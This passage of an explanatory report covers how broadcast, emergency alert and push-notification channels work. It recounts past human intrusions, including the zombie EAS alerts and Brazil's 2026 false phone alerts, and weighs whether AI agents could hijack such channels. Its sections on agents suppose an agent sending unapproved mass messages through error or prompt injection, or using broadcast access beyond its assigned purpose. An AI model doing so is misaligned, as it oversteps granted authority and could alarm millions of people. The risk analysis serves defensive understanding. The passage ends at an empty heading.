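# AI agents and the takeover of broadcast, emergency alert and notification channels

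## What are these channels, and who is allowed to send on them?

A mass-reach channel is a system through which one sender can send a message to a very large number of people at once. Television and radio are the oldest. Governments also run emergency alert systems, which interrupt programmes and sound alarms on mobile phones. Companies with popular apps can send push notifications, short messages that appear on the screens of phones with the app installed. People have broken into all three kinds of channel. In June 2026, for example, hackers broke into Brazil's civil defence system and sent a fake "extreme alert" to millions of phones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Millions in Brazil Get Fake Government Mobile Alert After Hack* (2026).

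Could an AI agent send a message to millions of people without permission, and what would happen if it did? An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, it might read a company's email, look up a customer's record and send a reply, all from one instruction given that morning.

Sending authority is the permission, held by a person or a program, to send a message on a mass-reach channel. An agent without this authority could intrude on a channel and use it anyway. An agent could also already have sending authority, because a company has given it the job of writing customer notifications, and then send something that nobody at the company wanted. This could result from a mistake or from prompt injection, where someone plants text in material an AI system reads and the system treats it as an instruction.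 False alerts, which warn of a danger that does not exist, also come from both intruders and authorised officials who make a mistake.

### Television and radio

A programme starts in a studio, or on a computer that plays out a schedule, and travels over a link to a transmitter that may be many miles away. The transmitter sends it to every receiver in range. National networks and satellite broadcasters also use a ground station to send the signal up to a satellite, which relays it to local stations, cable companies or household dishes. Cable companies collect the stations' signals and pass them on to subscribers.

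The United States had 33,632 broadcast stations in June 2025, and 11,974 of them were relays that only repeated another station's programming. These figures come from *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order on the security of emergency alerts from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telephone networks.

The company that holds the licence has the authority to broadcast, and it delegates that authority to whoever is on shift and to its scheduling software. Editors may review a recorded programme in advance, but live output gets a short delay at most, and no outside body clears it first. Nobody makes editorial decisions after the signal leaves the studio. Each device along the route forwards the sound and pictures that reach it, so controlling one of these devices can give someone as much control over the broadcast as controlling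 the studio. The FCC's 2026 security rules therefore cover the alerting equipment, the link between studio and transmitter, and any remotely managed equipment that routes, processes or inserts programme material.

Viewers can verify almost nothing about a broadcast. An ordinary television plays whatever signal it receives, and the station's logo is part of the picture, so an intruder can copy it. A doubtful viewer can change channels to see whether other stations are reporting the same story.

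### Emergency alerts on radio and television

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) is the US system that interrupts radio, television and cable programmes with official warnings. The regulator, the FCC, counts about 25,800 participating stations, cable facilities and satellite services, though it thinks this figure is somewhat high. An alert can reach them by two routes.

The older route runs from station to station. A station begins an alert with a burst of audio tones that encode the type of emergency, the area affected and when the alert expires. Equipment at other stations detects the tones and, if the alert covers an area its station serves, repeats it on air for more stations to pick up. The FCC calls this a daisy chain. The design predates the internet and works without it, and the FCC decided in 2026 to keep it as a backup.

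The newer route goes through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), the US federal gateway through which authorities send alerts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. The government created IPAWS in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, when each warning network still needed its own procedure. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) explains, an official now writes one message in FEMA-approved software and picks which networks should carry it (broadcasters, mobile phones, weather radio, internet services). Stations fetch their copy over the internet. This version can hold more than the tones can, including extra languages and map coordinates, and a station that has both must broadcast the internet one. The system saves considerable time in an emergency, but it also means that one account can send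 on several mass-reach channels at once.

The President and more than 2,000 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies may send alerts through IPAWS, though no President has yet used it for a nationwide alert. The National Weather Service issues the vast majority of EAS alerts. A 2020 audit cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 70% of the population lived under a local authority with access to IPAWS. Elsewhere, a local official may have to ask a state official to send the warning.

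FEMA grants sending authority in stages. An organisation first signs an agreement and receives a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to the gateway. With that alone it can exchange messages with other authorities but cannot warn the public. To send public alerts it must apply again, and FEMA then switches on specific permissions for named members and a set geographic area. FEMA (2016) instructed organisations to have the certificate installed in their alerting software and to give it to no one else. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* also requires each authority to show every month, in a training copy of the system, that it can compose and send a message.

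Before a real alert goes out, the person who wrote it goes through a checklist and, according to a FEMA process chart, "obtains approvals, if applicable". Whether a second person reviews the text therefore depends on the authority. IPAWS then authenticates the sender, checks that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol (the standard format for such alerts) and passes it on within seconds. Neither automatic check tests whether the danger is real, so a correctly formatted warning of a nonexistent flood would pass both if it came from a valid account.

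Stations must also carry a President's alert at once. Carrying state and local alerts is voluntary, but most stations do so as a public service. Their equipment selects which of these alerts to repeat by the place codes they contain.

A station can check that an alert from IPAWS came from an authorised sender and was not altered. This check, called message authentication, relies on a digital signature. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message, known as a hash, and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender holds. The station's equipment decrypts the hash with the matching public key, computes its own hash from the message it received, and compares the two. If someone has changed a word on the way, the hashes differ and the station must reject the alert. A match proves that the sender's key signed this exact text, but not that the right person used the key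 or that the text is true.

The tones that carry alerts from station to station have no signature because they can hold very little data. US rules also still let stations air internet alerts without a signature, though in June 2026 the FCC proposed closing this gap. People at home get only the tones, the banner and the voice, so they have to trust that the sender is who it claims to be.

### Emergency alerts on phones

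Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) is the US system that sends official warnings to mobile phones. As with EAS, an authority writes the message and IPAWS authenticates it. The authority must have permission to send phone alerts. IPAWS then passes the message to the mobile operators. Operators join voluntarily, and FEMA vets each one and signs an agreement with it before connecting its network.

From there most operators use cell broadcast, a way of sending one message to every phone in range of chosen cell towers, without using phone numbers. To text a million people, a sender needs a list of their numbers and has to send a million messages. With cell broadcast, the towers in the danger area transmit the alert once, and every compatible phone nearby picks it up, including those of visitors. The sender never learns who received it. The UK's system needs neither a phone's number nor its location,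 according to the official government guide *About Emergency Alerts*.

A US alert can be up to 360 characters long, with a version of at most 90 characters for older networks. Operators must cover the whole target area and reach no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it, although the FCC makes exceptions for older equipment and for phones with location services turned off. In 2021 letters to the FCC, AT&T said it retransmitted an alert every 60 seconds, while Verizon said it did so once, a minute after the first transmission. Repeats reach people who enter the area late or whose phones missed the first broadcast. If an alert were false, repeats would widen its audience until somebody cancelled it.

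Nobody at the mobile operator judges the content. Like a television viewer, the phone's owner sees an official-looking message with no visible proof of where it came from. An advisory report to the FCC in 2016 described several ways false messages could in principle enter the system, including through fake cell towers. Ten years later the FCC knew of no reported case in which such an attack on WEA had succeeded, and it took this as a reason not to impose new security rules on phone alerts. The absence of reports is real evidence about WEA in the United States, but little evidence about systems elsewhere. In Britain, *About Emergency Alerts* is part of a government website that lists current and past alerts, so anyone who has a working connection and thinks to look can check whether the alert on their screen is genuine.

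### Push notifications

An app's operator can send push notifications without being granted the right by a public authority, whether it is a bank, a newspaper, a game studio or a food delivery firm. An emergency alert goes to a geographic area, whereas a push notification goes to an app's users wherever they are, so it can reach only the phones that have the app and allow its notifications.

Apple's *Setting up a remote notification server*, a guide for app developers, describes how a notification reaches an iPhone. When someone installs an app, the app obtains an identifier for that phone and passes it to its operator's server. To send a notification, the server sends the text and the identifier to Apple. Apple delivers the message over an encrypted connection that it keeps open to the phone, and can store the message if the phone is offline. The phone's operating system then shows it, even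 when the app is not running.

Many operators send notifications through a delivery service. Google's *FCM Architectural Overview* describes how Google's service works. The operator sends a message to Google's servers, which can copy it to everyone subscribed to a topic, such as football scores. The servers then pass it to the transport layer for each kind of phone, which is Google's own for Android phones and Apple's for iPhones. A notification to an iPhone user may therefore pass through three companies' systems.

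The delivery companies check who is sending. Apple accepts requests only from a server that has proved its identity with a token or a certificate. But the operator decides what to send and when, and the steps Google lists don't include a review of the wording. If the operator wants an editor to approve each message, it has to arrange that internally.

According to Google's description, a person can write a notification in an online form, but an operator that wants full automation has to let software compose and send the requests. Programs with permission to send have therefore been an ordinary part of this channel for years. An operator could replace a fixed program with an AI agent without any change at Google or Apple, and neither company would necessarily notice. The recipient sees the app's name and icon and cannot tell whether an employee, a script or an agent wrote the message.

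### Why an alert commands attention

Emergency alerts are designed to be hard to ignore. In Britain, a phone may sound a siren for about ten seconds even if it is set to silent. The user must acknowledge the message before using the phone as normal, according to *About Emergency Alerts*, a help page from the mobile operator EE. The government tells the public to "stop what you're doing and follow the instructions in the alert."

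Alerts are slightly less disruptive on American phones. Under FCC rules, a phone must show an alert as soon as it arrives, but may not cut off a call or data session to do so. The rules also allow manufacturers to let users mute the sound, and users can opt out of every kind of alert except the national one. Since 2025 the FCC has also required operators to support "silent alerts", for which the authority sending the alert can turn off the sound, the vibration or both. This is meant to prevent alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many. On television and radio, EAS alerts interrupt the programme.

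Messages on these channels also get their force from the sender's name. An alert carries a government's authority, and readers trust a news app's notification as much as they trust the newspaper. A push notification is easier to miss because it usually makes no sound when the phone is on silent, but customers will read a message about their money that appears under their bank's name. People trust these messages because of the channel, before they have considered the content. Official warnings depend on that trust to save lives, since people have to act on them before they can confirm them. People would give the same trust to a message sent by an intruder or a malfunctioning agent.

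### From one agent's failure to a public event

Escalation here means that one agent's local failure becomes a public event. Suppose a bank's agent misreads an instruction and tells one customer that their account is frozen. The customer complains, an employee apologises, and the matter ends. If the agent makes the same error while controlling a notification account that reaches ten million phones, the bank faces a crisis within minutes, and it can correct the message only after people have read it.

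The suspected pathway from an AI agent to public harm has four links:

1. The agent gains sending authority, because someone grants it or because it gets hold of someone else's.
2. A message goes out that nobody with the right to approve it has approved.
3. People receive the message.
4. Their response causes harm.

Human intruders have completed the first three links on real channels. For AI agents, the whole pathway is an inference, and any link could fail. An agent might hold the authority and never misuse it, an approval step might stop the message, the alert might go out at four in the morning when people are asleep with their phones off, or everyone might see it and ignore it. The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of each later link given the ones before it. As an illustration, if each of the four links had an even chance,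 the chain would be completed one time in sixteen.

That arithmetic is not reassuring when the links are very unequal. Cell broadcast and push delivery are designed to make the third link nearly certain once a message is sent, so much of the system's security depends on the first two. The fourth depends on people, who may panic, look for confirmation or do nothing. A false alert can also have a delayed effect by making people less willing to believe the next true one.

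## What happened when intruders took over television and radio?

People have been breaking into broadcasts since at least 1966, when an 18-year-old in the Soviet city of Kaluga announced on air that nuclear war had begun with the United States. Few intruders since have tried anything so alarming, and most have reached a modest audience for a few minutes.

The requirements for an intrusion have changed more than what intruders do. In the 1970s and 1980s, intruders needed a transmitter and a suitable place to use it. Several recent intruders needed only an internet connection and a device that a station had failed to secure. An AI agent acts through software, so it could hardly have carried out the older intrusions by itself, but the newer ones involve work it could at least attempt.

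### When intruders needed a transmitter

On 26 November 1977, someone claiming to speak from outer space talked over a news bulletin on Southern Television, which served the south of England. The speaker talked for six minutes about the destiny of the human race and a coming disaster, while the pictures continued almost as normal. The broadcasting regulator confirmed that the transmission was the first of its kind, and nobody ever identified the speaker.

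The American film channel HBO lost its satellite feed for about four and a half minutes just after midnight on 27 April 1986. Viewers along the East Coast saw a text message signed "Captain Midnight" that complained about the subscription price. The sender was John MacDougall, who sold satellite dishes and had a second job at a satellite ground station in Florida. A man overheard him bragging and tipped off the authorities. Investigators then matched the lettering on the screen to a machine at the ground station, where he had been alone that night. He pleaded guilty, paid a $5,000 fine and served a year's probation.

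Congress responded by making satellite jamming a felony. The following year somebody put a religious message over a film on the Playboy Channel, and a jury convicted an engineer at the Christian Broadcasting Network, who maintained his innocence. In both cases the convicted man's job gave him access to a powerful transmitter and permission to use it, but not to send that message on that channel. A company that gives an AI agent access to a broadcasting system for one purpose takes a similar risk that the agent will use it for another.

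On 22 November 1987 a man wearing a mask of the television character Max Headroom interrupted broadcasts on two Chicago stations. He appeared for about 25 seconds during the sports report on WGN-TV and, two hours later, for almost 90 seconds during an episode of *Doctor Who* on WTTW. His remarks were garbled, and the second appearance ended with a woman spanking him with a flyswatter. The intrusions made the national news the next day, but investigators never identified him.

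### Satellite channels in wartime

Overpowering a satellite signal from the ground still takes a strong transmitter. Governments and armed groups have used the method in wartime. During the 2006 Lebanon War, Israel overloaded the satellite transmission of Al Manar, the channel of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, and showed the group's leader in crosshairs. In March 2016, Israelis watching *Big Brother* through private satellite dishes saw propaganda from the Palestinian armed group Hamas for a little over three and a half minutes.

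In the spring of 2024, pro-Russian material replaced the satellite feeds of several European channels, including BabyTV, which makes programmes for toddlers. Several European governments complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates satellite use. Its radio regulations board found that the interference appeared to come from ground stations in Russia and asked Russia to stop it.

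Iranian state television has lost control of its output at least three times since 2022. In October of that year, during mass protests, a group calling itself Adalat Ali interrupted a broadcast for 12 seconds. It showed the supreme leader in flames with a target on his forehead, along with pictures of four women who had recently died in the protests. In June 2025, during the Twelve-Day War with Israel, intruders broadcast footage of women protesting against the compulsory headscarf and a call for public outrage. Only satellite viewers saw it, reportedly because the intruders had used satellites to get in. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, replaced the normal programmes. The timing suggests a wartime operation but doesn't establish who ran it.

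The wartime message closest to a false alert went out on radio. On 5 June 2023, stations in Russian regions bordering Ukraine broadcast a fake address by President Putin. The speaker declared martial law and a nationwide mobilisation, and told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. Most hijackers insult or lecture their audience rather than use a head of state's authority to give it emergency instructions.

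### American radio stations in 2025 and 2026

On 23 November 2025, racist audio replaced the commentary during a live American football game on the Houston sports station KFNC. The station was using backup equipment because a power cut the day before had damaged equipment at its transmitter site. According to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025), hackers exploited a vulnerability in the backup equipment. Staff shut down the hijacked feed and restored the normal programme within the hour.

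The intruder in Houston also played emergency alert tones and advertised an online artist's social media accounts. The artist denied involvement, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder. In June 2026 someone showed screenshots from the same artist's video channel alongside a pornographic video on Jak TV, a station in Jakarta. The artist denied involvement in that intrusion too. An intruder can put anybody's name into a hijacked broadcast, so the name is poor evidence of who did it.

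Four days before the Houston intrusion, a public radio station in the Richmond, Virginia, area had carried unauthorised material, also on its backup feed. DysruptionHub's *A string of radio hijacks exposes a deeper broadcast weakness* (2026) describes several cases from smaller stations. In September 2025, a low-power station in Des Moines aired obscene lyrics and a false emergency message. The intruder had changed the password on the station's device, and staff had to reset it. Another station, in the town of California, Missouri, had two intrusions in one week.

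The FCC blames this series of attacks on remotely accessible equipment that broadcasters had not secured properly. When it adopted its new security rules in June 2026, it wrote that successful attacks had continued into that year. The details of the 2026 cases are less certain. A Facebook post described a takeover of a Michigan station on 5 April, with sped-up Disney music, fake alert audio and then silence. DysruptionHub confirmed that the station and the post existed, but not how long the takeover lasted or how it happened.

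Reports of broadcast intrusions call for some caution because strange broadcasts can have other causes. In October 2025, listeners to Horizon Radio, a community station in the English town of Milton Keynes, heard one swear word repeated for almost half an hour. The incident was attributed to a contract dispute with the company that provided the audio link to the transmitter. In 2007, several websites claimed that intruders had put a grainy photograph on a Washington television station, but the cause was a malfunction in an old piece of equipment.

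The American radio cases as a whole are well established, though, and they exploited an old weakness. The FCC traces similar attacks to a hoax warning about zombies in 2013. In 2016 intruders broadcast sexually explicit material on several stations, and the manufacturer of the devices told its customers to set new passwords and protect the equipment with firewalls. Devices from the same manufacturer were also involved in the 2025 attacks.

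Between those two waves, intruders played a rap insulting Donald Trump on radio stations in several states. A station in Salem, South Carolina, broadcast it on a loop for at least 15 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Radio stations in several states hacked with anti Trump rap*. Similar incidents occurred in Seattle, Louisville and San Angelo, Texas. The Salem station said it had found the suspected hackers' internet address and given it to the FCC.

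Intruders in 2025 needed no new technique, since public advice had covered the problem nine years earlier. Small stations often have no security staff, and nobody has a reason to check a device that has worked for years without trouble. The number of exposed devices therefore probably falls much more slowly than warnings accumulate.

### The AI newsreader of December 2023

At about 10:30 pm on Sunday 10 December 2023, a Dubai resident was watching BBC News when the screen froze. A message in capitals appeared: "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI-generated newsreader then presented a bulletin about Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons, with distressing footage.

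Khaleej Times' *Cyberattack disrupts TV services, rattles some residents with graphic content from Gaza* (2023) includes accounts of the evening from several viewers, including him. A woman who had children in the room said that every channel she switched to showed the same thing. The intruders had got into the service that supplied all the channels, so she had no other channel to compare the bulletin with.

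The unlicensed service streamed channels to set-top boxes over the internet. A Dubai security executive told the newspaper that someone had probably compromised its servers, and that illegal services often have weak protection. BBC News was on the screen when the interruption came, but nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone broke into the BBC. The provider apologised and said it was investigating. The problem was still unresolved the next day. If the messages continued throughout, this was one of the longest takeovers on record.

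Two months later, Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) attributed the interruption to a group the company calls Cotton Sandstorm. The group belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the country's armed forces. Under the name "For Humanity", it had posted videos of itself breaking into three streaming services. News outlets and viewers in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada reported matching interruptions.

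The FBI, the US Treasury and Israel's cyber directorate also held the group responsible. Their joint advisory, *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), adds that the operation affected a streaming company based in the United States. The FBI also warns that the group exaggerates its intrusions and sometimes invents them, so its own videos are weak evidence. The independent reports from three countries are stronger evidence. None of these sources gives the size of the audience. The US government offers up to $10 million for information about the group.

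The group's members broke into the services and put the bulletin on air, and AI generated the presenter who read it. The FBI lists other AI services that the group used to alter voices, enhance photographs and generate images. Neither the FBI nor Microsoft describes an AI system choosing a target or taking part in the break-in.

Microsoft had not previously seen an Iranian group make AI a key component of its messaging. The practical benefit was probably small. A generated newsreader spared the group the need to find a presenter and show a real face, but a recording of a person could have delivered the same bulletin. The group and its allies also ran many operations without AI presenters. Operations that combined hacking with propaganda rose from about one every two months in 2021 to 11 in October 2023 alone, according to Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic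 start*.

### What an AI agent could take over

The American radio cases are more relevant to AI agents than the Dubai case, even though only the Dubai case is known to have involved AI. Replacing a presenter with software changes what viewers see but doesn't make the channel easier to break into. In the radio cases, an outsider only had to get past a badly protected device that anyone could reach over the internet. Doing so didn't require a transmitter or being near the station, so the physical barriers that would have stopped software in 1986 were absent.

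The radio cases show that some people could take over broadcasts, but they are not direct evidence of whether any AI system has the skill to do so or would try. The public accounts attribute none of these intrusions to an AI agent, although several of the intruders remain unidentified.

The search for vulnerable devices was already automated before anyone had AI agents. Matt Krick, who has given talks on the security of emergency alerts, told DysruptionHub that a new audio server for his radio stations logged about 90 login attempts on its first day, before he had advertised its address. Most of those attempts probably came from simple programs, which can try addresses all day. An agent would add little to this search, but it could matter more at the next stage, which is recognising that a device belongs to a radio station and deciding what to do with it. So far a person has presumably made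 that decision, and many people who stumble on such a device will have had no interest in broadcasting anything.

This argument applies less to the satellite cases. The internet has given intruders a new way in, but overpowering a satellite signal still requires powerful ground equipment. An agent could use that equipment only if somebody had connected it to software the agent could control, so this older method remains largely closed to agents.

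### How much reach did intruders get?

Most takeovers whose length is known ended within an hour, and many within five minutes, which is some reason for calm. One possible exception occurred in March 2002, when members of the Falun Gong religious movement hijacked cable television in the Chinese cities of Changchun and Songyuan to protest against persecution. Accounts of how long it lasted range from ten minutes to four hours. The authorities later convicted 15 people and sentenced them to up to 20 years in prison.

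Audiences were also usually small. Press accounts name only a handful of America's tens of thousands of stations, and one of those was a low-power station that covers only part of a city. The targets that were easy to reach over the internet tended to be small, while the intruders who reached national audiences mostly did so by satellite. An agent that could do only what the radio intruders did would therefore have had a local audience, well below the millions that define the worst case. The main exception is the Dubai operation, whose targets were exposed to the internet and had viewers in at least three countries, because streaming services, unlike radio stations, don't have a local coverage area.

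Stations found out quickly, but not always through their own monitoring. Some learned of the 2025 intrusions only when listeners reported alert tones mixed with bigoted material, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*. Obscenity and racial slurs prompt people to complain, so stations might not detect every kind of message as quickly. Staff also have to be able to act once they know. The Houston station could switch off the hijacked feed, but the Des Moines station first had to recover a device whose password the intruder had changed.

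Even a short takeover can deliver a false warning, which takes only a few seconds to read out or show. In June 2007 a Czech art group tampered with a camera in the Giant Mountains that supplied live views to a Sunday-morning programme on national television. Viewers saw a computer-generated nuclear explosion in the landscape, followed by white noise. The explosion looked authentic, and the only clue that it was fake was the group's web address on the screen. The broadcaster considered legal action, and people in the local tourism industry were outraged.

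## What happened when emergency alert systems were broken into?

Someone who breaks into an emergency alert system needs only a few words, because the system supplies the siren, the official name and the audience, whereas the Czech art group had to make its explosion look real. In three American cases between 2013 and 2020, intruders reached the viewers of a few television stations, the residents of one city and the cable subscribers of one rural county. In June 2026, an intruder in Brazil reached millions of phones in one night.

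### Ten false alerts in Brazil

Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, ordered the creation of a phone alert system, Defesa Civil Alerta (Civil Defence Alert), in 2022, and a trial began in 11 cities in August 2024. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Brazil's emergency alert system* reports that the system covered the whole country by October 2025. It uses cell broadcast and has two levels of alert. A "severe" alert makes phones beep. An "extreme" alert sets off a siren even on a silenced phone, and officials are supposed to send one only when lives are in immediate danger, for instance from a landslide or a flash flood. Correio Braziliense's *Susto na madrugada* (2026) reports that the system had carried 2,507 alerts by 20 June 2026, including 227 extreme ones.

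During the night of 19 to 20 June, an unauthorised person sent ten false alerts. Revedilho (2026), in *Invasão sistema da Defesa Civil*, reported that nine went out by cell broadcast and one by SMS. The best timeline comes from a document the national civil defence secretariat sent to the Federal Police, described in Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026). One alert went to Rio de Janeiro at 11:41 pm on Friday, and another went to Curitiba, the capital of the southern state of Paraná, four minutes later. The rest followed between 1:20 and 1:23 am on Saturday, which means eight alerts in about three minutes if the total of ten is right.

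Wolnei Wolff, the national secretary for civil defence, said that staff blocked the intruder's access but that the intruder got back in. He did not say when they did this, but it was presumably in the hour and a half between the Curitiba alert and the later ones. Staff took the whole platform offline at about 1:30 am, seven minutes after the last alert on the government's list. That may have prevented further alerts.

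Reports from the public support this timeline. According to the Brazilian newspaper O Popular, people in Curitiba received the message at about 11:45 pm, and people in São Paulo, Brasília and the north-eastern city of Aracaju received it at about 1:30 am.

Some messages contained only the word "misantropia", meaning hatred of humanity, or "misantropi4". Others announced an alien attack or insulted the reader in teenage slang. None described a plausible disaster or told anyone to do anything, but they set off the real alert siren. A 71-year-old man in Brasília, who takes medication to sleep, told Correio Braziliense that it went off on his phone and his wife's, and that he lay awake almost until dawn. "I thought the world was falling apart," the actress Monica Iozzi said in a video quoted in BSS's *Brazil probes possible cyberattack on alert system* (2026).

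### How many places and how many phones?

Accounts differ on where the first alert was sent. The Next Web placed it in Paraná at about 11:40 pm. Wolff also named Paraná at his press conference, though he added "if I'm not mistaken", according to Brasil 247's *Governo identifica 10 alertas após possível invasão hacker* (2026). The document for the police puts Rio first. It is probably more reliable, since it gives times to the minute and officials wrote it after they had been able to check.

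The number of states is less certain. Revedilho counted at least seven, including the Federal District around Brasília, while Correio Braziliense's edition of 23 June counted six. Both figures are probably too low, because press accounts together name places in nine states and the Federal District, although for some of those places the only source is residents' reports. Sources also differ slightly on the number of alerts. The government counted ten, while The Record's *Suspected cyberattack triggers false emergency alerts across parts of Brazil* reports "at least a dozen".

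Nobody has published an official count of the phones that received the alerts. Wolff said he could not give a precise estimate but that, judging by the places involved, the number was in the millions. A figure of 30 million has circulated, which The Next Web attributes to a German outlet, Ad-hoc-News. The seven state and national capitals that Correio Braziliense listed as affected had about 27 million inhabitants at the 2022 census. To reach 30 million phones, the alerts would have had to reach nearly everyone in those cities and a few million people outside them, in the middle of the night. That is possible, because an alert area can include suburbs, but the evidence supports only "millions".

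### How did the intruder get in?

The government's explanation changed within two days. At first its technical staff thought that someone in Curitiba had created an irregular user registration, then created more as staff blocked them. In the later document for the police, the government said instead that hackers may have used the credentials of two civil defence agents in Pará, an Amazonian state more than 2,000 kilometres north of Paraná. The alerts to Rio and Curitiba came from one agent's account, and the rest came from the other's. This would explain how the intruder came back after staff blocked the first account.

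A login from Pará should not have been able to send alerts to Rio. Wolff said that the system confines each user to their own state, so that someone registered in Paraná, for example, "would never be able" to alert another one. The secretariat told the police that there were signs this rule had not worked, and that the account had sent or tried to send alerts to areas where it should have had no permission. The press accounts don't explain why the rule might have failed. If it had worked, the intruder could have alerted only Pará. The incident would have covered a much smaller area, but it could still have been large, because Pará has about eight million people.

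Someone who claimed responsibility gave a similar account of the break-in to TecMundo, a Brazilian technology site. *'Misantropia'* (Camacho, 2026) reports that this person claimed to have used old logins from public leaks and said that the system did not require a second proof of identity. The person said they acted out of boredom and dislike after Brazil beat Haiti at the World Cup. The authorities have not confirmed any of this. The interview appeared about a day before the newspaper report on the Pará credentials, which slightly supports the claim, but anyone could easily have guessed that stolen passwords were involved.

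The government has not said how the credentials were obtained. Matheus Puppe, a researcher in digital law, told Correio Braziliense that the case was "basically social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up access. The evidence doesn't establish that, because an intruder could instead have found a password in an old leak.

The intruder is unlikely to have bypassed the platform by imitating a phone tower, though The Next Web left that possibility open in its early report. A fake tower reaches only nearby phones, and these alerts appeared within minutes of each other in cities on opposite sides of the country. The government's records of two user accounts also point to the platform. Anatel said it had found no sign that anyone had compromised its own systems.

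The Federal Police opened a preliminary investigation on 20 June and do not appear to have published any findings since. Parliament has not obtained an answer either. On 23 June Senator Damares Alves asked the justice and integration ministers what the government had done about the incident. The Senate assigned a rapporteur to the justice request (*Requerimento n° 480, de 2026*) only on 20 August, and it lists no rapporteur for the integration request (*Requerimento n° 479, de 2026*).

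It is also unclear what crime this was. Secretaria de Estado da Justiça e Cidadania do Paraná's *Nota oficial* (2026), a statement by the state's justice department, argues that the intrusion could in theory fall under Brazil's anti-terrorism law, which punishes seizing control of a means of communication with 12 to 30 years in prison. But the law requires a motive of xenophobia or prejudice based on race, colour, ethnicity or religion, and hatred of all humanity does not clearly meet that requirement. The ordinary offences that Revedilho lists, such as breaking into a computer or endangering a public service, carry at most five years.

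### The cost of switching the system off

While the platform was offline, from 1:30 am on Saturday until some time on Sunday, Brazil could not use it to send real warnings. The system had carried an average of three or four alerts a day since the trial began, so a real warning could easily have been needed. None of the press accounts mentions a disaster that struck without warning in that time. The shutdown also removed the only channel that could have sent a correction to the same phones, so officials had to correct the message through the press and social media.

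The integration ministry, which runs the platform, restarted it on Sunday 21 June without restoring the state agencies' access. Only the national disaster centre, Cenad, could send alerts, so states had to request them from Cenad. Tiago Schnorr, who coordinates monitoring and alerts at the national civil defence, gave no date for restoring the states' access because his colleagues were still testing the system. The arrangement made a repeat less likely, but it added a step before local officials could warn residents about hazards such as a rising river.

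A safer version of the platform was already in development before the intrusion. Wolff could not say when it would be ready.

Losing the alert system may do more harm than the intruder's messages. The intruder sent eight of the ten alerts within a few minutes, but the government took more than a day to restore a restricted service. An assessment of what a malfunctioning AI agent could do to such a channel should include the outage, because officials would probably have to switch the channel off in that case too, at least until they understood what the agent had done.

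### The zombie alerts of February 2013

On the afternoon of 11 February 2013, an emergency alert interrupted a talk show on KRTV, a TV station in Great Falls, Montana. A deep voice said that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living, and warned viewers not to approach them. Stations in Michigan and New Mexico carried the same message later that day. KRTV quickly told viewers that it had not sent the alert and that there was no emergency. The voice came from a video a man had put online in 2008 to promote his website. He denied involvement in the intrusion, and the authorities never publicly identified who was responsible.

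The intruders gained access to alerting equipment protected only by "default passwords and inadequate security measures", according to FCC chairman Brendan Carr in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). A default password is the one a device ships with, and it stays in place until somebody changes it. Carr presented the FCC's June 2026 security rules as a response to "the very types of vulnerabilities" behind the zombie alerts, which had happened more than 13 years earlier. In the meantime, in February 2017, an intruder had played the same zombie warning on a radio station in Winchester, Indiana, and the county sheriff's department had to tell the public that nothing was wrong.

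The intruders broke into equipment at individual stations, and that equipment put their message on air with the usual tones and banner. They did not need an IPAWS account, so the system's checks on senders did not apply. Breaking into individual stations also kept the audience small.

Two days later the hoax aired again, this time without an intruder. The hosts of a morning radio show in La Crosse, Wisconsin, played a recording of the alert and laughed about it. The recording still included the coded tones at the start. Equipment at a local television station detected the tones and broadcast the zombie warning to its viewers. Because the tones were unsigned, the equipment had no way to verify that they came from the authorities.

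That accident is as relevant to AI agents as the intrusion is. A station could reasonably let an agent choose and edit clips for a news programme. If the agent used a recording that contained live alert tones, as the La Crosse producers did, other stations could repeat a false alert even though nobody had authorised the agent to send one. No such case involving an agent is known, but people have made this mistake, and the older relay system works the same way whether a person or a program prepared the audio.

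### Sirens in Dallas and a radiological warning in Washington State

At about 11:40 pm on Friday 7 April 2017, all 156 of the outdoor warning sirens in Dallas, Texas, began to sound. The city uses them mainly for tornadoes, and no tornado was coming. They sounded on and off until about 1:20 am, when technicians shut the whole system down. City officials said somebody had set the sirens off by radio, not through the city's computers. They believed the person had been in or near Dallas, since the signal had to come from close by.

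The sirens carried no words, so the alarm itself was the only false information the intruder gave the public. People reasonably called 911 to find out what was happening. Dallas received about 4,400 calls that night, and some callers waited as long as six minutes for an answer. Anyone calling about a fire or a heart attack waited in the same queue. Of the four cases, this one is the clearest evidence that the public's response to a false alert can put people in physical danger.

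In February 2020, an intruder got into a cable company's alert equipment, and subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, received a false warning of a radiological incident. The warning was more plausible than the one about zombies. The county is largely rural and has about 33,000 inhabitants, so the message could have reached only a small fraction of the audience in the Brazilian case. Much less is publicly known about this case than about the others.

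The Dallas intrusion required a transmitter near the city, so it is closer to the satellite takeovers than to the recent radio hijackings, and just as hard for an agent to copy. The other three cases resemble the radio hijackings. The intruders in Montana and Jefferson County went through alert equipment, and in Brazil, according to the government, someone logged in to an online platform.

### Could anyone have spotted the false alerts?

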